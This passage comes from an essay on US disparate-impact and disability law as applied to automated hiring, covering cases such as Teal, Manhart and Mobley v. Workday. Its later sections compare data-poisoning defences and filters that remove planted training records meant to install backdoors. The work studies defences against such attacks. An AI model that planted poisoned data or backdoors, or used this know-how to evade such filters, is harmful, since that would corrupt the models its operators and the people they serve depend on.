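| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.7 |

Black candidates were ultimately promoted at a higher rate than white candidates. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four in Connecticut v. Teal (1982). Justice William Brennan reasoned that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so promoting 11 Black candidates did not make up for the exam's exclusion of 22 others. The state could still defend the exam by showing that it was job-related.

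Justice Lewis Powell objected that a disparate impact claim is about a group. He argued that plaintiffs who use group figures to prove discrimination shouldn't be able to ignore the final figures for the same group. He also feared that some employers would abandon tests and hire by quota. Powell was right that the law fits together awkwardly, because after Teal an individual can challenge a single stage but still needs group statistics to show that the stage has a disparate impact.

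The Teal decision matters for automated hiring because software often rejects people in stages. The insurance company cannot excuse a discriminatory quality check by hiring more of the Hispanic applicants who pass it. But the plaintiffs in Teal belonged to a group of 48, and the ruling would not have solved the problem of proving disparate impact for a group of four.

### Changes in federal enforcement since 2025

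The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, supported using disparate impact law against biased hiring software until 2025. On April 23 of that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejected disparate impact liability on the ground that it creates a nearly irrebuttable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. By May the commission had deleted its guidance on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

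On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It reasoned that almost every hiring practice affects some protected group more than others, so an employer who may have to pay for unequal results has a reason to hire by race. The Office argued that the government may not pressure employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government to do. In its view, disparate impact law is constitutional only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination.

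The Office therefore narrowed each of the three steps. Plaintiffs must prove that a particular practice caused the disparity and must identify an equally effective alternative. Employers need to show only that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The Justice Department told businesses that using SAT scores, aptitude tests or criminal record checks would not be unlawful just because results differ between groups.

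Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a reply on July 1. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes their arguments in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They pointed out that since 1964 Title VII has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, regardless of motive. They objected that the Office had relied heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo opinion in Ricci and had offered no evidence that the established law pushes employers into hiring by race. They also warned that the opinion from the Office would encourage employers to use AI screening tools without checking whether the tools predict job performance.

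On job-relatedness, the former leaders have the better argument. Congress required the employer to prove that a practice is related to "the position in question", but the Office would presume this before anyone has looked at the position. Its list of presumptively job-related practices includes aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, the kinds of practice that Duke Power lost over in Griggs. The Court decided that case on the basis that nobody had proved intentional discrimination, yet the Office explains it by pointing to signs of such intent, such as the company's segregated jobs and when it introduced the tests.

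The Office's criticism of the paperwork is stronger. To show that test scores predict performance, an employer has to document up to 34 items that the Guidelines call essential, a heavy burden for a small firm. The constitutional question is also open. The Supreme Court avoided it in Ricci, and in Louisiana v. Callais (2026) it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The former leaders object that Callais concerned electoral districts, but the justices could extend its reasoning to employment.

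The opinion doesn't change the statute or bind the courts. The Office also expressly left age discrimination law out of its analysis because the Constitution gives age less protection than race.

The administration has continued to withdraw older policies. In July 2026 it moved to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report the make-up of their workforce each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Investigators used those reports to help decide where to look, although the reports could not show selection rates because they cover employees and not rejected applicants. Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the commission voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records.

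The commission also plans to rescind the 1978 Guidelines. The proposal was under White House review in October, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule from federal regulations. Workers could still sue under Title VII and prove disparate impact with statistics, because the three steps are in the statute.

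### State and European law

Many states have their own discrimination laws, which state agencies can enforce whatever the federal government does. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim since October 1, 2026. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The audits compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but an auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must still publish the number of people in that category and their selection rate.

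European law calls a similar form of discrimination "indirect". EU directives prohibit a neutral rule that would put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Claimants can use evidence other than statistics, which may help members of small groups. The EU AI Act also classifies hiring systems as high-risk, so developers will have to examine their training data for bias and make sure it adequately represents the people employers will use the system on. An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

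### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He alleges that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

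Workday replied that it only supplies software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* She considered it plausible that the software had rejected him for reasons other than his qualifications, given the number of rejections, their timing and his claim that Workday had used biased training data.

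In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and gives the employer a rating of "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Workday argued that the applicants and employers were too varied for a joint claim. Lin answered that the applicants all share the question of whether the system disadvantages people over 40.

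A claim against a supplier could also help with the problem of small samples. Workday said about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. A trait that appears in one application in 10,000 would appear in about 110,000 of them. Those figures would be useful only if someone had recorded the trait and the software had treated the applications in a similar way.

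In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive reported. In June she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says the claims are false and that its technology looks only at qualifications. In her latest reported ruling, in early July, Lin refused to let the company appeal the age decision immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

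No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. On November 10, Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim from pursuing it together, and to deny class status for the other claims. It argued that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also said applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

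That comparison weakens the applicants' personal accounts as evidence, but it couldn't show a moderate difference by age, because most applications fail everywhere. A proper test would compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. A judge ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the data from Workday's own bias tests. Lin will hear both of Workday's November requests on March 9, 2027.

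## How does the law protect a person too unusual to form a statistical group?

The age claim against Workday depends on comparing large numbers of applicants. When only four people share a trait, no such comparison can prove much, so someone with that trait needs a legal rule that applies to her as an individual. US law has a few such rules, and the Supreme Court argued for them most clearly in a case about pensions.

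### An accurate average that an employer could not use

In the early 1970s, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power employed about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. Its pension plan paid men and women of the same age, seniority and salary the same monthly benefit. Because women live longer on average, the Department expected to pay them for more years, so it made them contribute 14.84% more from their wages than comparable men.

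In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court held that requiring women to pay more than men into a pension fund, because women live longer on average, was unlawful sex discrimination. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted in the majority opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) that women do live longer on average. But Title VII prohibits discrimination against "any individual" because of sex, and many women die younger than the average man. Such a woman took home less pay than her male colleagues throughout her career and got nothing extra in return. Stevens wrote that even "a true generalization about the class" is not a good enough reason to disqualify someone it doesn't fit. For example, if a job requires height, an employer cannot turn away a tall woman because most women are too short.

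The Department objected that nobody could tell in advance which women would die early, so equal contributions would make men subsidise women. Stevens replied that group insurance always involves subsidies. Healthy workers help pay for the medical care of sick ones, and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones.

The subsidy would also have been small. Suppose each man paid $100 a month and each woman $114.84. An equal contribution raising the same total would be about $102.47, so each man would pay about $2.50 more and each woman about $12.40 less. Ignoring an accurate average about a small group adds little to what each member of the majority pays.

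Two justices raised a better objection in separate opinions, which Leagle reproduces. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result but doubted the reasoning, pointed out that an employer can test job applicants but cannot find out when a particular employee will die. Chief Justice Burger, who dissented on this question, agreed that an employer cannot refuse women heavy work because women are weaker on average, since an individual woman can prove that she is strong enough. He thought employers should be allowed to use reliable statistics when no such proof is possible. The majority disagreed, so an employer may not use sex as a substitute for missing information even when it has no better way to predict.

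The Manhart ruling has limits. Stevens wrote that an employer could still set aside equal sums for each worker and let retirees buy their own pensions on the open market, where insurers could treat men and women differently. But in Arizona v. Norris (1983), the Court held that an employer may not offer only insurers that pay women less each month for the same contributions. The Court in Manhart also refused to order refunds of past contributions because it feared similar awards could ruin other pension funds.

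The most important limit is that the Department had sorted people by sex, a characteristic Title VII protects. If it had charged regular joggers more because they tend to live longer, a jogger who died at 66 would have had the same reason to object but probably no legal claim.

### What the ADA adds

Manhart would not help the applicant who stammers, because the insurance company's software sorts people by their pauses rather than their sex or race. She would rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act instead.

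The ADA prohibits employers from using standards and tests that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability or ...", unless the employer shows that the standard or test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. One person can therefore bring a claim without showing that anyone else failed. She has to prove that she has a disability, that it led to her rejection, and that she could do the job, with a reasonable accommodation if she is entitled to one.

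In the earlier example, three applicants who stammer failed, and the 98% pass rate for disabled applicants would not defeat their claims. The EEOC's legal guide *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022) explains that one person can be rejected because of a disability, however well other disabled people do. It also notes that the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, do not apply to disability discrimination. The planned repeal of the Guidelines would therefore not affect these claims.

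Under a second rule, if an applicant has impaired "sensory, manual, or speaking skills", the employer must choose and run its tests so that the results reflect the ability in question and not the impairment. The rule exempts tests meant to measure the impaired skill, such as a speaking test for a radio announcer. The insurance company might say that its test was always meant to measure fluent speech. It would then have to show that a claims handler needs fluent speech, or it would break the rule on screening people out.

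The employer must also make reasonable accommodations for the "known physical or mental limitations" of a qualified applicant, unless this would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. It could, for example, accept written answers or have an employee listen to the recording. According to the EEOC, an employer never has to lower its production standards or remove an essential part of the job.

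The next section of the statute, also on govinfo, lets an employer require that a worker not pose a direct threat to the health or safety of others. If an employer defends a test as job-related and necessary, it must also show that no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem. So even if the insurance company proved that pauses predict poor performance among applicants in general, it would still have to explain why it could not judge this applicant by her answers, which it had already recorded.

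The table compares these claims with those under Title VII.

| Type of claim | What the person must show | Group statistics | Employer's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment, as in Manhart | The employer treated her worse because of a protected characteristic | Not required | An accurate average is not a defence |
| Disparate impact | A neutral practice harms a protected group | Usually required | The practice is job-related and necessary |
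| Screen-out | A standard excluded her because of her disability | Not required | The standard is job-related and necessary, and no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem |

### Difficulties in bringing a claim

An applicant must first show that she counts as disabled, meaning that an impairment substantially limits a major life activity such as speaking. Courts once read this definition narrowly, so Congress passed the ADA Amendments Act of 2008 to restore broad protection, as the Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA)* explains. In the EEOC's view, a condition can qualify even if it is not severe or permanent, or if its symptoms come and go. A stammer that repeatedly interrupts someone's speech would probably qualify.

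The applicant in the example may find it harder to learn what happened, because she is told only that her application is incomplete. Unless she knows the software measures pauses, she has no reason to ask for another kind of test. She also has only 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 if a state or local law covers the employer too. The EEOC recommends that employers tell applicants what a tool measures, how it does so, and which disabilities might lower their scores, but it presents this as good practice, not a legal duty.

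She doesn't need to know the law to request an accommodation. Telling the company that a medical condition makes the test difficult counts as a request. So does telling the software supplier, and the employer would probably be responsible if the supplier ignored her. She can ask to be reassessed even after a poor score.

The ADA bars employers from asking about disabilities before they make a job offer, so the company can't ask every applicant whether they stammer, even though the answer would give the model information it lacks. The EEOC takes the same view of software that could identify an applicant's medical conditions. An engineer who trained a model to recognise stammering, so that the quality check would let those recordings through, might break one part of the ADA while trying to comply with another. The company may describe the test, ask whether anyone needs an accommodation to take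 it, and ask about an applicant's ability to do specific tasks. This protects applicants' privacy, but disabled applicants have to request accommodations themselves.

### Two cases about individual inquiry

Gene Arline taught elementary school in Florida from 1966 until 1979, when the school board dismissed her after her third relapse of tuberculosis in two years. She sued under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which covers organisations receiving federal money. In *School Bd. of Nassau County, Fla. v. Arline* (1987), Justice Brennan wrote for a seven-justice majority that the danger posed by some people with contagious diseases does not justify excluding all of them.

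The Court required an "individualized inquiry" into how the disease spreads, how long a carrier stays infectious, how seriously it could harm others, and how likely it is to spread. It did not decide whether Arline could safely teach, but sent the case back because the trial court had never determined whether she was contagious when the board dismissed her. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, arguing that Congress had not clearly warned organisations that accepting federal money would oblige them to consider employing people with contagious diseases.

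The second case concerned Casey Martin, a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder that made it painful and dangerous for him to walk a full course. The PGA Tour allowed golf carts in the first two stages of its qualifying tournament but not in the third. It refused to make an exception for Martin or look at his medical records. In *PGA Tour, Inc. v. Casey Martin* (2001), seven Supreme Court justices held that the Tour had to let him use a cart.

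The Tour argued that walking tires players and that everyone should compete under the same conditions. The trial judge found that Martin still had to walk more than a mile per round even with a cart, and that coping with his disability tired him more than walking the course tired his competitors. An exception for him would therefore not defeat the rule's purpose. The justices added that the ADA requires an individual inquiry, so refusing to consider his circumstances was contrary to the Act.

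Martin's case fell under the part of the ADA that covers businesses open to the public, so it is not a direct precedent for hiring. But its reasoning applies well to the pause score. If the insurance company measures pauses to find out who knows the answers, it should ask whether pauses show this for someone who stammers.

Assessing people individually takes time. In a similar case, another federal appeals court had ruled against a golfer partly because organisers would have to evaluate each request for a cart. That burden could be much heavier for an employer with 100,000 applicants, but the ADA requires accommodations only for known limitations, so the employer would not have to examine everyone.

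### Guidance on hiring software

The EEOC's 2022 document applied these rules to AI. One of its examples closely resembles the invented case. Video interview software that judges problem-solving ability from speech patterns is unlikely to score someone with a speech impediment fairly, and rejecting that person for a low score may be unlawful. Another example is a chatbot that rejects anyone with a long gap in their work history, including someone who stopped working for medical treatment. Judge Lin allowed a similar claim against Workday to proceed in June 2026.

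According to the document, a validated test may also be inaccurate for a particular disabled person. Validating a test means gathering evidence that meets professional standards and shows the test accurately measures or predicts something important for a job. Suppose an employer requires a score of 90% on a video game that tests memory. The game may measure most people's memory well, but a blind applicant with an excellent memory can't see the screen. A validation study shows how well a test works across the people studied, and the blind applicant may differ from all of them.

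In another example, a test correctly predicts that an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder would be distracted in the employer's usual office. The applicant may still be able to do the job in a quiet room or with noise-cancelling headphones, which the law may require the employer to allow. The test does not predict how the applicant would perform with these changes, and collecting more data from the usual office would not fix that.

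The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* warns that employers who design their software to be fair to blind applicants may still discriminate against applicants with autism or epilepsy.

The EEOC deleted its AI guidance in 2025, and it is unclear whether the commission still stands by the 2022 document. The Justice Department's guide was still online in July 2026, with no notice of withdrawal. Neither document ever had the force of law. The statute they explain is still in effect, but an applicant who cites the EEOC's examples can no longer assume that the agency would support her.

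### Criminal records

Courts also began to require a kind of individual assessment for people with criminal records, though on different legal grounds. In 1970 Buck Green, a Black man who had gone to prison for refusing military service, applied for a clerk's job at the Missouri Pacific Railroad. The company rejected him because it refused anyone convicted of more than a minor traffic offence. In Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad (1975), a federal appeals court held that this policy violated Title VII because it had a disparate impact on Black applicants and the railroad could not justify it.

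The railroad's policy had excluded 5.3% of Black applicants and 2.2% of white applicants. It rejected Black applicants more than twice as often as white applicants, but it would easily have met the four-fifths rule because the pass rate for Black applicants was about 97% of the rate for white applicants. In a second ruling in 1977, the court let the railroad consider convictions if it took account of the seriousness of the offence, the time that had passed and the nature of the job.

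The EEOC built its 2012 guidance on those three considerations. JustLeadershipUSA (2026), a campaign group founded and led by formerly incarcerated people, summarises them as what the offence was, how long ago it happened, and whether it matters for this job. The guidance also recommended letting people explain why the employer should not exclude them. In a yes-or-no record of convictions, a recent theft from an employer looks the same as a fight 30 years ago. The answers to the three questions supply some of the missing information.

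Colvin reported that the EEOC voted 2–1 on October 28, 2026 to rescind its criminal history guidance, with Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal dissenting. The EEOC announced that the change took effect immediately and did not restore the older policies that the guidance had replaced. Employers may keep any lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance. Before the vote, lawyers interviewed for Law360's *3 Things To Know If EEOC Ditches Criminal History Guidance* said employers would still face legal risks if they asked about criminal histories.

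JustLeadershipUSA points out that applicants can still sue under Title VII and that many state and city laws require employers to consider each person's history. The Green decision still binds federal trial courts in the seven states that the appeals court covers.

But a criminal record is not a protected characteristic. Green won because the policy disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and a claim like his depends on disparate impact law, which the federal government now wants to narrow. A white applicant with the same old conviction would usually have no claim under Title VII, even if the conviction was just as irrelevant to the job.

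### What it means to treat someone as an individual

Stevens wrote in Manhart that Title VII requires fairness to individuals rather than to classes. On one common view, an employer wrongs a person by judging her by facts about other people, even if those facts are true. The women in Manhart who paid extra for their pensions had done nothing to show that they would live longer than men.

Critics reply that every prediction about a person relies on facts about others. Suppose an employee listens to the applicant's recording and decides to hire her because her answers are good. He is assuming that people who give good answers usually handle claims well, and she may be an exception to that too. An employer that refused to generalise could not use qualifications, references or work samples.

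The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating someone as an individual means taking account of all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. Benjamin Eidelson, a legal scholar and philosopher, links the idea to respect for autonomy. He argues that we should give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her own life, and should not treat her choices as if her group membership had determined them.

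These accounts explain what went wrong in the invented case more precisely than a ban on generalising would. The insurance company had the applicant's answers on file and never considered them. Eidelson might add that those answers reflected her decision to study for the job, while her pauses were not something she had chosen. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's account, her complaint would be much weaker if the company had only the timings and could get nothing more at a reasonable cost.

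Neither account fully explains Manhart. Nobody could have predicted when each employee would die, and a pension fund that considered sex along with every other available fact would have been using more relevant information than one that ignored sex. The Court still prohibited charging women more. Stevens reasoned instead that sorting workers by race, religion or sex tends to preserve old assumptions about those groups. That is a good reason to prohibit some accurate generalisations, but it depends on the history of particular groups, and people who share a rare pattern of pauses may have no such history.

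The ADA is closer to Lippert-Rasmussen's account because it often requires an employer to look for better evidence about one person. The undue hardship standard limits how much the employer has to spend. But the ADA also bars employers from asking about disability before an offer, even when the answer would be relevant. More information can make a prediction fairer to an individual while exposing her to prejudice or taking away her privacy.

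### People with no protected characteristic

Suppose another applicant pauses for two or three seconds because he likes to plan each sentence. His recording contains the same silences as that of the applicant who stammers, his answers are just as good, and the quality check rejects him too. Because he has no impairment, the ADA doesn't require the company to do anything for him, though it may require the company to offer her another kind of test.

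Besides the characteristics in Title VII, federal employment discrimination law covers disability, genetic information and age for people 40 and older. If he was 50 and the pause rule excluded many more people over 40 than younger people, he might be able to bring an age claim. Otherwise, an employer can usually reject him for a bad reason or for no reason. Stevens observed that before 1964 employers could act on assumptions about men and women "whether or not the assumptions were valid". Employers can still act this way on most assumptions about people who pause before speaking.

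There are reasons for leaving this gap. Everyone is unusual in some way, and a duty to investigate every difference would make it almost impossible to use general rules in hiring. Legislators concentrated on characteristics that employers had long used to exclude people. Someone misjudged by one employer over an ordinary quirk can also usually apply to another, but this last argument is much weaker when many employers buy the same software. Cen and Raghavan's proposed right to be an exception would not depend on whether the person belonged to a protected group.

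## What would these legal tests require of filters, detectors and training methods?

Title VII and the ADA govern how employers treat people, so they apply directly when the insurance company's quality check turns an applicant away. Deleting a recording from a training set does not itself deny anyone a job, although the resulting model may later reject someone who speaks in a way it never learned. The legal tests are therefore only an analogy for training data, but they still help, because judges have spent more than fifty years deciding how much exclusion a useful rule can justify.

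| Legal test | Question for a filter or detector |
|---|---|
| Job-relatedness | Does being unusual on this feature predict the harm that the filter exists to stop? |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Would another filter stop as much harm and remove fewer legitimate people? |
| No "bottom line" defence (Teal) | Whom does each stage remove, whatever the final model looks like? |

### Does being unusual predict the harm?

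Suppose the company's check rejects 100 recordings in a month because of long silences. Staff listen to them and find that 80 came from dropped connections and 20 from people who stammer. Long silences are a fairly good sign of damage overall, but the 20 recordings from people who stammer are undamaged. The company could look for a feature more closely tied to damage, such as complete digital silence. Dropped connections often leave it, while a speaker's pauses usually contain some breathing and background noise.

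Some filters fail this test. *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studied a defence that deletes records lying far from their nearest neighbours with the same label. The task was to predict income from census records, and false records planted by the researchers amounted to 10% of the data. With no defence, false records describing women lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 76.8%, and those describing men lowered it to 79.3%. With the defence, accuracy fell further, to 65.5% and 69.5%. The attacks kept the false records close to genuine ones, so the defence could not reliably identify them by distance. An employer with similar evidence about a hiring test could not show that the test was job-related.

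### Checking every stage

In Teal, Connecticut could not excuse a discriminatory exam by promoting more of the Black candidates who passed it. An engineer might similarly try to make up for a filter that deletes 60 of 200 minority recordings by counting each of the remaining 140 about 1.4 times. This restores the minority's share of the training set, but if the deleted recordings were the ones with the longest pauses, the model still has no examples of such speech.

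The analogy to Teal is weaker for training data, because deleting a recording doesn't take away anyone's right to compete. If the final model were just as accurate for people with long pauses, the deletion would have harmed none of them. Checking each stage of training mainly helps locate the source of an error. The Teal ruling does apply directly to a check that rejects live applicants.

Either way, the auditor needs to know whose data the filter discarded. Labels that depend on the same faulty measurements as the filter can create an apparent bias, as Agarwal and colleagues found with their kneeling workers, so the auditor should get at least some labels from another source, such as people who listen to the rejected files.

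### An audit of two filters

Suppose the company has to choose between two filters for a training set of 10,000 recordings.

| Recordings | Number | Filter 1 removes | Filter 2 removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 95 (95%) | 94 (94%) |
| Majority | 9,700 | 194 (2%) | 291 (3%) |
| Minority | 200 | 60 (30%) | 16 (8%) |

Filter 2 misses one more planted recording than Filter 1 but keeps 44 more minority recordings. It also deletes 97 more majority recordings, so it deletes more genuine recordings in total (307 against 254). An engineer who compared only these totals would choose Filter 1, even though it deletes almost a third of the minority's data. Filter 2's extra majority deletions are 1% of that group's data, and thousands of similar recordings remain. If the four-fifths rule were applied to recordings, Filter 1 would fail because minority recordings survive at 71% of the majority's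 rate, while Filter 2 would pass at 95%.

Filter 1's advantage of one percentage point may be due to chance. With 100 planted recordings, the standard error of each detection rate is more than two points. The company would have to test each filter on about 4,000 planted recordings to be reasonably sure of a one-point difference. If the difference is real, an attacker can cancel it by planting 120 recordings instead of 100. Filter 1 would miss 5% of them, or six, which is as many as the other filter misses out of 100.

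On these figures, one point of protection does not justify losing 44 minority recordings. That could change if six planted recordings were enough to install a working backdoor and five were not. The company should therefore train a model on the recordings each filter keeps, then measure how often the attack succeeds and how accurate the model is for each group. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues made a similar comparison, protecting minority images from deletion barely reduced security.

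The company should also look at more than the difference between groups. A filter that deleted 30% of both groups would have no disparity, but it would do nothing for the minority and would harm everyone else. Critics call this levelling down, and it happens in practice. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) compared several ways of making predictions from US census data fairer. One method, which sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise error rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex.

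A stricter definition would prevent this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) counts an alternative as less discriminatory only if it is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. The drawback is that Filter 2 would not qualify if its extra deletions lowered accuracy for the majority by even a tenth of a point.

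It is less clear who should decide how much protection to give up. Courts disagree on how effective an alternative must be compared with the existing practice. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) reports that some courts have required an "equally effective" practice, while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". Under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, the company could probably keep Filter 1.

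A security engineer can measure how many attacks each filter stops, but she should not set the tolerance alone, because her employer probably judges her on attacks and not on which applicants the model later gets wrong. Someone who is responsible for both kinds of harm should set it, preferably before anyone sees the results, and write down the reason. If the matter reaches court, a judge will decide. Black and colleagues argue that judges should also make a company justify its measure of performance, because it can rule out every alternative by defining performance narrowly enough.

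### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Suppose a model judges ten applicants and gets eight right. It could have made its two mistakes on any of 45 pairs of people, so 45 different sets of decisions are equally accurate. Some put both mistakes in one group, while others spread them across groups. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Black and colleagues conclude from it that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists.

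They also argue that employers should have to look for a less discriminatory alternative. Applicants usually have to identify the alternative themselves, but they rarely have the data or expertise, while developers already train and compare many models. This view has some precedent. Soon after Griggs, a federal appeals court held in Robinson v. Lorillard that an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative would work as well with less racial impact. The 1978 Guidelines also call for employers to search for alternatives when they validate a test, though the EEOC now plans to rescind the Guidelines.

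A search for alternative models at the lender Upstart shows what can go wrong. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, which approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. By varying the model's inputs and training settings, the monitor found several alternatives with smaller gaps. It counted an alternative as equivalent if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Filter 2 would probably pass under this rule. Upstart declined the monitor's approach, saying that the alternative would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The process took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

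Computing time is a smaller obstacle, at least for simple models. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, worked out when a developer can reasonably stop. If training one more model costs *c*, and *b* is the value of reducing the disparity by one unit, the developer can stop when

$$b \times (\text{expected reduction in disparity from one more model}) \leq c$$

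The developer cannot know the expected reduction, but the method gives an upper limit on it that holds with high probability, and the company could show that limit to a court. Hays and colleagues tested the method by training about 4 million models on public lending, housing and employment data, at an estimated cost of $165. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between models trained in the same way, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point.

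These results may be too optimistic for industry. Each training run used a sample of only 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger datasets to cost more and differ less from one another. Picking the model that looks best also exaggerates the gain. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) chose the model with the smallest gap from 100 candidates and then tested it on new data. On census data, the gap shrank by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. On a much smaller credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant improvement.

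Laufer and colleagues also examined theoretical limits on what a test can achieve. A company might argue that if qualified people are more common in one group, an accurate test has to select a larger share of that group. Suppose 60% of 980 majority applicants and 40% of 20 minority applicants are qualified. A perfect test would select 588 and 8. Selecting four more minority applicants would equalise the selection rates at 60% and add four errors in 1,000 decisions, for an accuracy of 99.6%. The company's argument therefore works only if its test is more accurate than that. The argument weakens as the minority's share of applicants shrinks. But the calculation shows only that such a set of decisions exists, and a developer may have no realistic way to find it.

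Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Laufer and colleagues prove that a developer with full information about the population could still get as close to that model as it liked with a reasonable amount of computation. Real developers have only samples, and a flexible enough model can memorise the right answer for everyone in one dataset and select everyone in another, giving perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second. Such a model would be useless for new applicants, so a court cannot rely on measured performance alone and must also ask whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to work in future.

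Applicants may eventually be able to show that an alternative exists without building it. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the best combinations of accuracy and equality that a model of a given size can achieve. An applicant's expert could fit the formula by training as few as seven small models, then extrapolate to the size of the employer's model. The expert would still need test data, a small part of the training data, and estimates of the size of the employer's model and its training set. So far, the researchers have tested the formula only on synthetic data.

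This research concerns predictive models. Engineers can also vary a filter's settings, so a similar search seems feasible for filters, but these results do not show how much it would achieve. Retraining cannot give a model information that is missing from its inputs, so a reasonable search would include new inputs, such as a transcript.

### A defence that looks within each group

Xu and colleagues developed an alternative to ordinary poisoning defences called Robust Fair Classification (RFC). It divides the training data by both label and group, so that it compares high-earning women, for example, only with other high-earning women. Within each part, it finds the direction *v* in which the records vary most, and scores each record *x* by how far it lies from the average *μ* in that direction:

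$$q(x) = (x - \mu) \cdot v$$

The program tests deleting about a tenth of the records at one end or the other. For each option, it retrains the model without those records and checks the model's accuracy and fairness on a separate, clean validation set. It then makes the most helpful deletion and repeats the process.

The table gives results for census data containing false records equal in number to 15% of the genuine ones. The figures in brackets are the percentage-point gap between women and men in the share of high earners the model correctly identified. SEVER is a standard defence that looks for unusual gradients without regard to group.

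| Defence | No attack | False records describe women | False records describe men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% (3.7) | 68.6% (4.7) | 77.5% (22.1) |
| SEVER | 81.2% (4.0) | 76.5% (4.8) | 75.5% (9.1) |
| RFC | 81.1% (4.1) | 80.0% (3.7) | 79.5% (5.3) |

RFC was more accurate and fairer than SEVER under these attacks, and it did little harm when there was no attack. On the COMPAS criminal records it was usually more accurate than SEVER, but in several tests it narrowly missed the researchers' fairness target. They planted no records in the smallest of the three racial groups there, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well RFC protects a rare group from a direct attack. Their main results also omit how many genuine records each defence deleted from each group, which the company would need for its audit.

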